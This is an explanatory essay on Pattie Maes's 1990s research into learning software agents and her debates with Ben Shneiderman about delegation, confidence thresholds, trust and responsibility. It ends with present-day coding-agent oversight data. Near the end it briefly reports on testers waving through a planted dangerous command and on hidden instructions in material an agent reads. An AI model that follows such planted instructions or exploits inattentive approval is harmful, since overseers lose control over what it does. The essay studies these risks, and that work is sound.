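# Pattie Maes's 1990s research on software agents that act for their users

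## What Maes meant by a software agent and why she thought people would need one

Pattie Maes is a professor at the MIT Media Lab who led some of the best-known early research on software agents, programs that learn what a person wants and act for that person. During the 1990s she and her students built agents that sorted email, arranged meetings, picked out news articles, recommended music and traded second-hand goods. She made her best-known case for them in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", published in 1994 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

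Maes earned a doctorate in computer science and artificial intelligence in Brussels in 1987 and then moved to MIT, where she first worked with Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky on robots that could act on their own. She later talked about software in similar terms, comparing her programs to animals sensing a world of bits and bytes, according to *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (MIT News, 1995). By 1997 she was running the Media Lab's Software Agents Group and had helped to found a Boston company, Agents, Inc., later called Firefly Network, to sell the technology. In *Intelligence Augmentation* (1998), an interview with Edge, she said she had given up trying to build a stand-alone machine as intelligent as a human and now wanted to help people deal with more tasks and more information.

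The idea of handing computer work to an agent was older than Maes's research. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) credit the idea to Nicholas Negroponte, who wrote about it in 1970 and later founded the Media Lab, and to the computer scientist Alan Kay, who took it up in 1984. Around 1990, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Digital all produced videos of imaginary assistants that behaved almost like people, but nobody knew how to build one.

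### Direct manipulation and its alternative

People mostly used their computers then, as they often do now, by direct manipulation. The user starts every action by pointing, clicking or dragging, and sees the result at once. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1982. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from his public debates with Maes that year. For Shneiderman, direct manipulation meant small, fast, reversible steps, with the screen responding within a tenth of a second. Maes objected that it leaves the user to begin every task and watch for every event. She wanted to add what Kay called indirect management, in which user and agent both start actions, watch events and carry out tasks.

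In the 1997 debate, Maes listed four ways a software agent differs from ordinary software. It is personalized, because it holds information about one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can bring something up without being asked. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive and updates its record of the user's interests as they change.

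Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built in her lab, is a small example. It ran alongside a Web browser, recorded every page the user visited and extracted the keywords that kept coming up. It then followed the links on the current page a few steps ahead to see where they led. Someone who had read a lot about scuba diving and then opened an entertainment site might get a notice that one of the links led to pages about diving in Florida.

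Maes chose the word "agent" with a travel agent in mind, someone who buys a ticket for a client based on what the client likes. She preferred to avoid "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent", which she thought caused even more trouble than "agent" alone. She did not require an agent to have a face on the screen or converse in English, and most of the agents she knew of did neither. Her early papers describe interface agents, which are software agents that help with a particular application, such as email, by working in it alongside the user.

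### The argument for delegation

Her case begins with the computer of twenty years earlier. One person used each machine, and files stayed where that person had put them unless he or she changed something. By 1997 people were using their computers to view the World Wide Web, where many authors worked without a common plan and pages appeared, moved and vanished from one day to the next. Maes thought that the way people interacted with the earlier computers did not suit the Web.

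The users had also changed from professionals to consumers, and Maes remarked that consumers could not even program their video recorders. Her *Scientific American* article *Intelligent Software* (Maes, 1995) opens with recorders all over the world blinking 12 noon because their owners had never set the clock.

Her third premise was that people were using computers for more and more tasks and had more and more to keep track of. In other parts of life, she argued, people with too much to do eventually hand some of it over, even work they could do themselves, as professors do to students and managers to assistants. "There is no other solution than to delegate," she told the audience. She expected computer users to reach the same point and need extra eyes to look out for things and extra hands to deal with them.

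A confusing environment and an untrained public are reasons to make software easier to use, but easier software need not be an agent. Only the third premise, that there is more to do than one person can attend to, is a reason to have someone or something else do the work. Even then, an overloaded person could respond in other ways, such as leaving things undone. Maes was firm that easier software would not be enough. "I don't think designing better interfaces is going to do it," she said in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, which Elon University quotes in a database of predictions.

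### Shneiderman's displays

Shneiderman thought better interfaces could do a great deal, and he brought videos to demonstrate this. His FilmFinder plotted about 1,500 films as colored points on one screen, with the year of release along the bottom and popularity up the side. The user could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, press a button to keep only dramas or only action films, and zoom in on the corner with recent, popular films. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking a title brought up the film's description and cast. A typical screen of the time held about 40 icons, but Shneiderman wanted 4,000 items or more, arranged so that people could see everything available and find their way through it.

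Shneiderman's second display was harder for Maes to answer. It showed 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days each had waited for a decision on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and a great many cases had taken much longer. The display also had some odd yellow streaks, which his team at first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that all of them came from one county on one day, on the same charge of narcotics possession, because the police had made a series of drug busts. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate a pattern like that. The example is an especially strong objection to an agent that learns from its user's past interests, since nobody had been interested in those streaks until they appeared.

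Maes replied that he had chosen examples that suited his case. His users were professionals, and his data were well organized. Every film has a year and a length, so a designer can use those as the axes of a chart. Web pages in 1997 had no such standard attributes, and she saw no way to chart them. She was right about the Web, but that did not prove that agents were the better approach. Most people came to rely on search engines, which rank pages by methods the user never sees but run only when the user enters a query.

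Maes also denied that people had to choose between an agent and a good display. She described an agent as operating an application much as its user does, like someone who looks over the user's shoulder and offers to take over some of the routine work. Users would still need a good display to find what the agent missed, since no agent could predict every film they might want to see. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight the parts of the screen where a particular user's favorites tended to appear.

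Maes's best reply was that even if her car came with a flawless interface for engine repairs, she would want someone else to do them. "I just don't want to bother with fixing cars," she said. People sometimes feel the same about choosing a film, and would rather wait for a suggestion than adjust a panel of sliders. The third premise applies here, because FilmFinder makes a search quick and pleasant but somebody still has to do it.

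Shneiderman conceded that collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked, was an important approach for many fields, and he praised Firefly, the recommendation service from Maes's company. But when he looked for agents on Firefly's website, he found only a pleasant page of things to click. He said he could accept adaptive methods "below the table" as long as the part the user touched stayed predictable. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. By the end, they largely agreed on design but still disagreed about how much a program should do unasked. Neither had presented a test comparing a display with an agent on the same task, though Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users.

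### Competence and trust

Maes's 1994 article described two problems in building a useful agent, both quoted in the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*. The first is competence, or how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second is trust, or how to make sure that the user feels comfortable delegating tasks to the agent. Maes held that neither of the two existing ways of building agents solved either problem.

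One way was to let users write the rules. In Object Lens, later called Oval, a system by Kum-Yew Lai, Thomas Malone and a colleague, a user could create a mail-sorting agent by writing rules that moved incoming messages into folders. The rules then ran by themselves. Maes and Kozierok objected that the user had to do all the difficult parts: notice that an agent would be useful, decide to make one, spell out its knowledge in an abstract language, and revise the rules whenever habits changed. The agent's competence was therefore limited by its owner's effort. Users' trust in the agent also suffered, because they had to rely on their own programming skill.

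The other way was to have experts supply the knowledge in advance. UCEgo, which David Chin described in 1991, helped people use the Unix operating system. It used a large store of facts about Unix and a set of goals to plan when to volunteer information or correct a user's mistaken belief. Building such a store took an enormous amount of work, and little of it carried over to the next application. The knowledge was also fixed once the experts had finished, so the agent couldn't adapt to different people or to changes in one person's habits. Trust was a problem too, because somebody else had programmed the agent and its user might have no idea how it worked or what its limits were. Maes and Kozierok added Shneiderman's argument that people feel they have lost control when an agent is sophisticated and independent from the start.

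Maes's alternative was an agent that starts with very little knowledge and learns by watching its user. She and Kozierok wrote that the knowledge-based approach may well do better if everyone performs a task in the same way. Agents that followed user-written rules also did better commercially than her criticism would suggest. They were the kind already on sale in 1995, and in the 1997 debate Maes herself said that the commercially successful agents relied on either user programming or machine learning.

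### What became of her forecasts

Maes expected learning agents to be on sale soon. When the *Wired* interviewer asked when her mail agent would become a product, she answered "I suspect in the next two years", according to Elon University. In January 1998, after those two years had passed, the product she mentioned to Edge was Microsoft's Office 97. Its assistant based its help on the sequences of actions people typically take in a given task, which is quite different from learning how one person handles mail.

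Nwana and Ndumu (1999), two researchers at British Telecommunications, checked her promise more systematically in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, where they distinguished a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, an agent watches its user work in a program, learns, and suggests better ways of doing the task. They judged this unproved "even in demonstrator applications" and thought that researchers had quietly dropped it. In the weak form, an agent holds a profile of the user and uses it on the Web. Recommenders of films, books and CDs had fulfilled this form of the promise.

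In the strong form of this criticism, they expect more than Maes and Kozierok had offered, since the 1993 agents were meant to automate what the user already did, not to advise the user on how to do it better. Another of their criticisms is harder to answer. It concerns whether agents reduce work, which Maes had promised first in the title of her article. Tom Mitchell and colleagues, who had built their own learning calendar assistant, wrote in 1994 that nobody had yet shown that such learning could significantly reduce a user's workload, and Nwana and Ndumu found the question still open five years later.

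In a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, Maes predicted that the average person would have many digital "alter egos" working in different places at once. People would speak and gesture to these agents, which would appear as "living" entities with animated faces. Maes soon moved away from some of this. When Shneiderman read out the sentence about living entities in 1997, she answered that he was quoting her group's other work, such as its synthetic characters. But the sentence comes from the article on software agents, so he had some reason to speak of an old Pattie Maes and a new one. She also had not used speech in her own research, mainly because speech recognition often failed on her accent.

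The boldest forecast in that article was that almost anyone would have the kind of support staff only a privileged few had. Companies now offer something like it with language-model agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and use software tools. OpenAI's Dots, open to $20-a-month subscribers since December 2, 2026, can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They keep working after the user has left, ask for approval before sensitive actions and appear as fuzzy characters that the user can name (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. It had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

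## How the agents learned what their users wanted

Maes and her student Robyn Kozierok built their agents to test the hypothesis that an interface agent can "program itself" if two conditions hold. People have to use the application in a repetitive way, so that the agent has regularities to find. Their habits also have to differ a great deal between people, because a programmer could simply build in habits that everyone shared. Email and calendars seemed to meet both conditions.

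The researchers decided by hand what information the agent could take into account. Their calendar agent described each situation by 32 details of the meeting, any meetings that clashed with it, and the user's schedule for that day and week. If a habit depended on anything else, such as the weather, the agent could not learn it.

### Memory-based learning

The calendar agent handled invitations to meetings. The mail agent, Maxims, learned to prioritize, delete, forward, sort and archive messages (Payne, Edwards and Green, *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, 1997). Both agents relied mainly on memory-based learning, which predicts what a user will do from what the user did in the most similar past situations. Kozierok and Maes took the technique from work that Craig Stanfill and David Waltz had published in 1986 (*A Learning Interface Agent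 for Scheduling Meetings*, 1992).

Whenever the user did something, the agent stored the situation and the action as a pair. For a mail message, the situation included the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had already read or answered it. The action might be saving the message in a certain folder.

When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent compared it with every situation in its memory, one feature at a time. It treated two values of a feature as close if the user had tended to respond to them in the same way. If a student accepted nearly every invitation from her adviser and from the head of her laboratory, the agent would treat those two names as close, even though it had no other information about either person.

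The agent gave each feature a weight based on how closely it had correlated with the user's past actions. The weight depended on the feature's value in the new situation. For example, the sender might get a large weight when a message came from a mailing list, because that address reliably predicted the folder, but a small weight when it came from a friend whose address predicted very little. The agent multiplied each feature's distance by its weight and added the results to get the distance between the two situations.

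The agent then looked at what the user had done in the five situations nearest to the current one. It scored each action based on the distances of the situations that had led to it, and predicted the action with the highest score.

This method keeps the examples themselves instead of turning them into general rules, so no detail is lost, and the agent can point to similar past cases when it explains a suggestion. Working out the weights takes a lot of computation, but the agent could do that overnight. It also deleted its oldest examples once the memory was full, which helped it keep up with changing habits. Kozierok and Maes knew that the agent might still adapt too slowly for a university, where timetables change often, so they wanted users to be able to warn it when their recent behavior was about to become a poor guide.

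### How the agent computed its confidence

Along with each prediction, the agent computed a confidence, a number for how sure it was. The calculation uses only those of the five nearest cases that lie within a maximum distance, which was 12 in the calendar agent. Let *a* be the number of these cases that support the prediction and *b* the number that go against it, with *b* set to 1 if there are none. Let *p* be the distance to the nearest supporting case and *q* the distance to the nearest opposing one. If *m* is the number of neighbors the agent consults, here five, then:

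confidence = (1 − (p/a) ÷ (q/b)) × (a + b)/m

Suppose an invitation arrives for a project meeting, and the user accepted in four of the five nearest cases. The closest of those four is at a distance of 2, and the one refusal is at a distance of 6. Then p/a is 0.5 and q/b is 6, so the first part of the formula is about 0.92. All five cases are near enough to count, so the second part is 1 and the confidence is also about 0.92.

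For an invitation to a less familiar kind of meeting, perhaps only three of the five cases are near enough to count. Two are acceptances, the closer one at a distance of 4, and the third is a refusal at a distance of 5. p/a is then 2 and q/b is 5, so the first part is 0.6. The second part is three fifths, and the confidence drops to 0.36. It drops both because the evidence is more evenly split and because the agent has seen so few similar cases.

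If p/a is larger than q/b, the formula gives a negative number, and the agent sets the confidence to zero. (Both papers print this inequality backwards.) Negative results usually occur when the five neighbors led to several different actions. If the user has only done one thing, no opposing case exists, and the agent sets the first part of the formula to 1. The second part then usually keeps the confidence low, since the agent has very little experience.

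The confidence formula measures how close the past cases are to the new one and how much they agree. It does not take into account how often the agent has been right, so a confidence of 0.92 does not mean that the agent is right 92 percent of the time. To find out how often predictions at that confidence are correct, a user has to look at the agent's record. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of that record, to help in choosing how confident the agent should be before it made a suggestion or acted on its own.

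### Corrections and made-up examples

Watching what people do often doesn't reveal why they do it. When the calendar agent made a wrong prediction, it explained the prediction and prompted the user to say whether it had given too much or too little importance to something, such as the person who had called the meeting. To do this, it kept importance ratings for people and topics, all of which started out neutral.

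If the agent expected the user to decline a meeting, but the user accepted and said that the person calling it was important, the agent raised that person's rating. The increase was a small fixed amount multiplied by how much more favorable the actual response was than the predicted one. From least to most favorable, the responses were declining, asking for another time, accepting, and canceling or moving another meeting to attend.

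The agents also used these ratings when several people needed a time to meet. Each agent scored each free slot by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation for that time. The agent arranging the meeting multiplied each person's score for a slot by that person's importance and added up the results. A person's importance was the sum of the ratings that the other participants' agents held for that person. Ratings could range from −100 to 100, so someone whose total was negative would push the meeting away from the times that suited them best.

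Users could also teach the mail agent directly. To have it file everything from one sender, a user made up a message with only the sender filled in and dragged it to a folder. The agent stored this as an example in which the blank features matched anything. The result was much like a user-written rule, but making it didn't require a programming language. Maes and Kozierok had not decided how much weight to give such examples relative to real ones.

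### Tests on invented people and real ones

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on an invented group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times, made up several months of meeting requests, and decided how each person would answer. They then fed the requests and answers to the agents and recorded the predictions.

The researchers reported results for seven agents. The graphs leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer, and confidence rose in the right predictions while staying low in the wrong ones. One agent could more easily identify the features that mattered because its user disliked standing weekly meetings, so it received many similar but separate requests. The agents also twice found a meeting time for the whole group. The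 first time suited everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand found no time that would have suited everyone better.

This is fairly weak evidence about real offices. The researchers chose the answers to fit fixed preferences, which guaranteed the regularities that the agents needed. The results are graphs without percentages, and the paper does not compare the agents with a simple guess, such as that the user will accept every invitation. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent and the agents to take longer to learn from them.

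They had based most of the invented people on real ones, but several of those real people had such similar preferences that the researchers made up others to get more variety. That similarity is slight evidence against their second condition.

Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University had better evidence, because real people used its calendar assistant. The program predicted details such as a meeting's location, length and day of the week. By 1994 Mitchell and his colleagues had reported that it learned several thousand rules about its users' preferences over about five user-years of use.

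Mitchell's assistant turned its examples into general rules, and Kozierok and Maes thought their method might predict better because it kept every detail. Payne and colleagues, at the University of Aberdeen, later compared the two approaches on 408 mail messages that belonged in 12 mailboxes. On average, their rule-learning program chose the right mailbox 65 percent of the time, and their nearest-neighbor program 57 percent. Both were almost perfect on two mailing lists with plenty of messages. On a smaller list, the rules still worked but the nearest-neighbor program did badly. It based each choice on the ten most similar messages, so messages from other mailboxes could outnumber the few from the right one.

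Maes's agents, including Maxims, differed from that program in consulting only five neighbors, but a folder with two messages would have caused them the same trouble. The averages also show why an agent needs a measure of confidence, since a program that filed every message at 65 percent accuracy would misplace about one in three.

### Asking other people's agents

A new agent has no information about its user and is of little use until it has collected enough examples. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) tried to shorten this period in *Collaborative Interface Agents*. Their mail agent, which worked with the commercial program Eudora, could send a description of an unfamiliar message to other users' agents to find out what those users would do with it.

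They tested this on about 100 real messages each from two graduate students, whom they called Calvin and Hobbes. Calvin's agent was new, while Hobbes's already had experience. On its own, Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently had suggestions to make, even with its confidence threshold set at only 0.1. When it could consult Hobbes's agent, it made confident and accurate predictions from the start.

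Both students saved messages from a music mailing list to read later, so Calvin's agent could rely on Hobbes's agent for those. But Hobbes deleted messages addressed to him personally after reading them, while Calvin filed his. If Calvin's agent had copied Hobbes in everything, it would have deleted mail that Calvin wanted to keep.

The researchers had each agent keep a trust value between 0 and 1 for every other agent on each kind of message. The value rose when the other agent correctly predicted what the user did and fell when it was wrong, and it changed more if that agent had been very confident. When the other agents' answers conflicted, the agent multiplied each one's confidence by its trust value, added up the products for each action and chose the action with the largest total. Its own confidence in that action was then set to the highest confidence among the agents that had suggested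 it.

That last step could go wrong. Suppose one adviser with a trust value of 0.9 suggests filing a message, with a confidence of 0.5, and two advisers with trust values of 0.3 suggest deleting it, each with a confidence of 0.8. Filing gets 0.45 and deleting gets 0.48, so the agent would choose deletion and report a confidence of 0.8, although it had little reason to trust either adviser that recommended it. Lashkari and colleagues said they were working on better ways to combine trust and confidence.

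Borrowing from other agents helps only where their users behave alike, which does not fit easily with Maes's condition that users have very different habits. She later loosened the wording. Brandeis University's lecture notes quote a version in which the repetition can occur across users as well as in one user's actions, and habits need only be "potentially different" from person to person.

### News, music and Firefly

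Maes's group also built agents that looked for things a user might like, a different problem from predicting the next action in a familiar task. NewT, short for News Tailor, picked articles from Usenet, a large collection of online discussion groups. According to *Interface Agents*, an overview of such programs, the user began by giving NewT examples of articles they would and would not read.

According to Payne and colleagues, NewT kept a set of profiles of the user's interests. It represented each new article by the words in it, compared the article with the profiles and showed the user the closest matches. When the user approved or disapproved of an article, NewT changed the profiles' ratings. It then applied a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modeled on evolution, dropping profiles with low ratings and making new ones by combining existing profiles or changing them at random. A random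 change might produce a useless profile, but it could also introduce a subject the user had never asked about.

Ringo, a music recommender from Maes's group, used collaborative filtering to find new music for its users, so it did not need to analyze the music itself. In 1995, MIT News described how its successor, HOMR, worked. New users filled out a survey of their tastes, and the program found their "nearest neighbors", the people whose answers were most similar, and recommended what those people liked. A related service, Webhound, did the same for Web pages, and its users could submit their lists of favorite pages as a shortcut.

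HOMR looked for people with similar tastes, rather than for similar situations in one person's past as the calendar agent had. This made the slow start much less of a problem, because a new user could draw on everyone else's experience after one survey, and the recommendations improved as more people joined. But this kind of recommender depends on people having tastes in common, so someone with very unusual taste has few similar users to draw on and gets less help.

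Maes took this technique into business with Firefly. The company sold software that let websites recognize their visitors and personalize what they saw, and Barnes and Noble was one of its customers, according to Edge. The paying customer was therefore the shop, not the person whose tastes the software learned. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998.

### What language models changed

A present-day language-model agent gets its general skill from training on vast amounts of text before its user starts working with it. It can read a whole message, whereas Maxims had only the addresses, the keywords in the subject line and a few other details. It also doesn't need to see dozens of examples to learn what filing a message or declining an invitation involves.

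An agent cannot learn from general text that Calvin files his personal mail and Hobbes deletes his. It still has to learn this from their past actions or by asking them. Asking has become much easier, because Calvin can now state his preference in one sentence and the agent can apply it to the next message. Maes's first condition, that behavior be repetitive, therefore matters less for preferences that people can put into words. People still have to notice that they have a preference and remember to mention it, which is part of the effort Maes wanted her agents to spare them.

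## Trust, control and responsibility

An agent that predicts its user's habits well is still of little use if the user won't let it act. Maes thought people would come to trust an agent as they would a new assistant, by watching it work. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," she told *Wired* in a 1995 interview quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database.

Maes and Kozierok argued that if an agent works independently from the first day, its user has had no chance to learn when it is likely to go wrong. If the agent starts out knowing almost nothing and improves over several weeks, the user sees what it learns quickly and what it keeps getting wrong. By the time it is good enough to act alone, the user has some basis for choosing what to hand over.

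In this argument the agent's slow start is an advantage, but Maes's group was also trying to eliminate it by letting agents learn from one another. An agent that borrows from other agents can have a high confidence level for the first message it handles, before its user has seen it handle any. Language-model agents have even less of a slow start, since they are capable from the first day. Their users can build up trust gradually only by restricting what the agent may do and relaxing the restrictions later.

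### Thresholds, explanations and reports

Maes and Kozierok let the user set two confidence thresholds. The agent offers a suggestion when its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, and acts without asking when it is above the higher "do-it" threshold. Suppose a user sets them at 0.3 and 0.8. If the agent predicts with a confidence of 0.92 that the user will accept an invitation, it accepts. If its confidence is only 0.36, it suggests accepting, and the user can agree or do something else. Below 0.3, it makes no suggestion.

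Each action had its own thresholds, so a user could set higher ones for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, a user might set the do-it threshold at 0.8 for filing messages and 0.95 for deleting them. With a confidence of 0.92, the agent would file a message by itself but only suggest deleting one. A cautious beginner could set every do-it threshold to 1, the highest confidence the formula can give, and lower them one at a time.

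The agent could explain a prediction by pointing to similar situations in which the user had taken the same action. Users could follow the explanation without technical knowledge because the examples came from their own past. It was also accurate because the agent had used those cases to make the prediction. A user might notice, for instance, that all the similar meetings belonged to a project that had since ended.

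The agent also recorded everything it did by itself and could show the user a report. The user could then tell the agent not to repeat an action. But the report came afterwards, and only if the user wanted it, so it was most useful for mistakes that somebody could still undo.

A high confidence score alone is not a good reason to trust an agent, because the agent computes the score from its own memory. If the user is about to go on leave and the agent has no information about it, the agent will accept next month's meetings with the same confidence as before. Users would have needed the planned graph of the agent's past performance to judge how reliable its confidence scores were.

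Maes still worries about how people interact with agents. In a later *Wired* article by Rogers, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she says that "extremely naive" engineers spend too little time on this, and she warns that misplaced confidence leads people to trust answers from AI tools when they shouldn't.

### Giving up some control

Shneiderman doubted that people would want an adaptive program. He argued in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (Shneiderman, 1997) that even occasional surprises put them off. They have to work out what has changed, they worry about what will change next, and they may not know how to put things back. Asking permission first helps, but it also interrupts them. He wanted people to record their own automatic routines, much as drivers hold down a button on a car radio to store a station. The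 program then does only what the user has specified. But the user must notice the repetition and set up the routine, which is the work Maes wanted agents to do.

Maes accepts in Shneiderman and Maes that people give up some control when they use an agent, but denies that they give up all of it. She compares this to telling a car mechanic what to fix without knowing exactly how the mechanic will do it. She doesn't mind not knowing, as long as the result is more or less satisfactory and she saves a lot of time. Maes also says that users should be able to bypass the agent and must never feel out of control.

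In her 1995 *Wired* interview, she had spoken of giving users at least the impression of control. That is a much weaker requirement, because a person can feel in control of a program while having little influence on it. The two thresholds give users more than this impression, since they determine whether the agent acts. A report gives them little more than the impression if nobody reads it. Shneiderman was not always careful about this difference either, and often wrote of preserving the user's "sense of control".

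An audience member asked how the two positions applied to cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes can be disastrous. Maes answered that she worked on a completely different kind of application, and that it is "not a big deal" if an agent recommends the wrong Web page. She had chosen such tasks because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman said that pilots and nuclear operators switch off automatic systems whose behavior they can't predict, and so may lose a system that could have helped in an emergency.

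Much of Maes's argument about control depends on restricting agents to tasks where mistakes do little harm, so that people can safely learn an agent's limits from them. Her mail agent barely met this condition, because a deleted message can matter a great deal. In her 1995 *Scientific American* article, she had already imagined agents with the authority to shop for their owners.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

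Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the debate had split researchers into two camps that should be working together. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), he proposed combining direct manipulation with automatic help, and having the program act when the expected benefits outweighed the expected drawbacks.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a certain action. Let *B* be the benefit of taking it when the user wants it, compared with doing nothing, and let *C* be the cost of taking it when the user doesn't. Acting is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that the program should act when:

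p > C/(B + C)

If wrongly filing a message causes as much trouble as correctly filing it saves, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly deleting a message does nine times as much harm as correctly deleting it does good, the threshold is 0.9. This is a reason to set higher do-it thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse, as Maes and Kozierok recommended. The threshold can also change with the circumstances. For example, withholding help that a user wants may be worse when he or she is in a hurry, so *B* rises and the threshold falls.

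Horvitz's program, Lookout, worked with Microsoft's Outlook. It read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a classifier that Horvitz had first trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. These three responses closely match those of Maes's agents. When Lookout could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month, so even a wrong guess tended to leave the user near the right place in the calendar.

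The calculation requires a probability, but the confidence values that Maes's agents compute are not probabilities. Suppose an agent is right only 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.92. If deleting a message requires a 0.9 probability of being right, the agent should not delete it. Someone also has to estimate the benefit of a correct action and the harm of a mistake, which vary between users. Maes left that judgment to the users, who might not make it carefully but knew which mistakes would bother them.

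### How people supervise agents now

Coding agents, which write and run software, offer a large-scale test of whether people come to trust agents gradually. The AI company Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the results. The longer people had used the agent, the more often they let it run without approving each action. Anthropic thought this suggested "a steady accumulation of trust".

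Maes would have expected this, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code's default settings required approval for every action, as Anthropic pointed out, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Those who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it, so that the users with long experience were the more trusting ones.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they did so especially when something looked unusual. That fits Maes's idea that people learn when an agent needs watching. It may also be because they approve fewer steps in advance, since a person who checks every step has less reason to interrupt.

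Figures from later in the year are less encouraging. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the agent's overall plans. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

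The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But their stakes were equally low throughout a session, so this does not easily explain why they became less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check as the default on most of its plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but wanted more independent evidence for the company's claims about security.

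These results support Shneiderman's point that asking permission has a downside. They also reveal a danger in the way Maes's agents learned. When a user approved a suggestion, the agent stored it as a new example of what they wanted. Someone who clicked "yes" without reading would be teaching the agent to repeat its own mistakes, and its confidence in them would rise. Higher tell-me thresholds would mean fewer questions, but the user would get less help while the agent was still learning.

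### Who is responsible

Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue when he opened the first of the 1997 debates, in January. He wrote that advocates of agents usually avoided the subject and that their designs rarely let people monitor what an agent was doing. He also objected to the language of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because he thought it encouraged newspapers to blame the computer for failures, when the cause was always a programmer or an operator.

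Maes had given some attention to who is responsible for an agent's actions. In a passage from her 1995 interview that appears in Rogers's article, she predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner didn't want. In her *Scientific American* article the same year, she asked whether users should be responsible for what their agents do, but left the question open. At the end of the January debate, she answered that people should take responsibility for their agents, and said she didn't see why the problem was any different from that of software in general.

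That answer doesn't fit well with her written position for the second debate, in March, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). There she repeated the *Scientific American* article's description of a future in which people would cooperate with agents instead of exercising complete control "(and taking responsibility for every move the computer makes)". She did not say who else would be responsible for the moves that users no longer answered for.

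An accident at the March debate illustrates the difficulty. Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event, and most of the pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman blamed himself for not giving proper instructions, Wexelblat as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

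The story supports Maes in one respect, since an ordinary camera raised the same question as an agent. But the camera followed a fixed rule that Shneiderman could have explained in a sentence. A learning agent's behavior depends on its designer's method and on months of its user's actions, and neither person may have foreseen the result. The explanations and reports in Maes's design therefore matter for responsibility as well as trust, because it is more reasonable to hold people responsible for an agent when they can find out what it is doing and stop it.

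### Agents with faces

Shneiderman thought that human-like characters made all these problems worse. He argued that they deceive users about what the program can do and take away their sense of having done the job themselves. He could point to commercial failures, including talking bank machines and Microsoft's Bob, which put cartoon characters on the screen as helpers.

By 1997 Maes no longer defended the "living" agents she had forecast in 1995. She said Firefly could recommend things and tell people about other users they might like to talk to, without any "little cute character on the screen".

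Removing the face may not be enough, however. One questioner cited Stanford research that found people treat a computer as human once it talks. If so, a language-model agent that converses fluently may mislead people about its abilities even in plain text, and OpenAI's Dots combine conversation with a cute character.

### Do agents make people dumber?

In 1995, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, made a more fundamental criticism in *Agents of Alienation* (Lanier). He argued that an agent differs from an ordinary filtering program only in the mind of its user. In his view, people defer to the program because they believe it is smart, and they change themselves "in order to make the agent look smart." They begin to think of it as a person, then think of themselves as being like it, and finally limit themselves to the categories it can represent.

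His example was an agent that learns that someone is interested in Balinese ritual, concludes that the person likes travel, and recommends a travel game show. If the person watches it, the agent's crude picture of them becomes a little more accurate. Lanier's *My Problem with Agents*, in *Wired*, names Maes and Negroponte as people who expected agents to make society more equal. Lanier replied that agents would expose people to a new kind of abuse, because advertisers would find out how the agents worked and design things to attract the agents. Willison's main worry about coding agents is a hostile version of this, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read.

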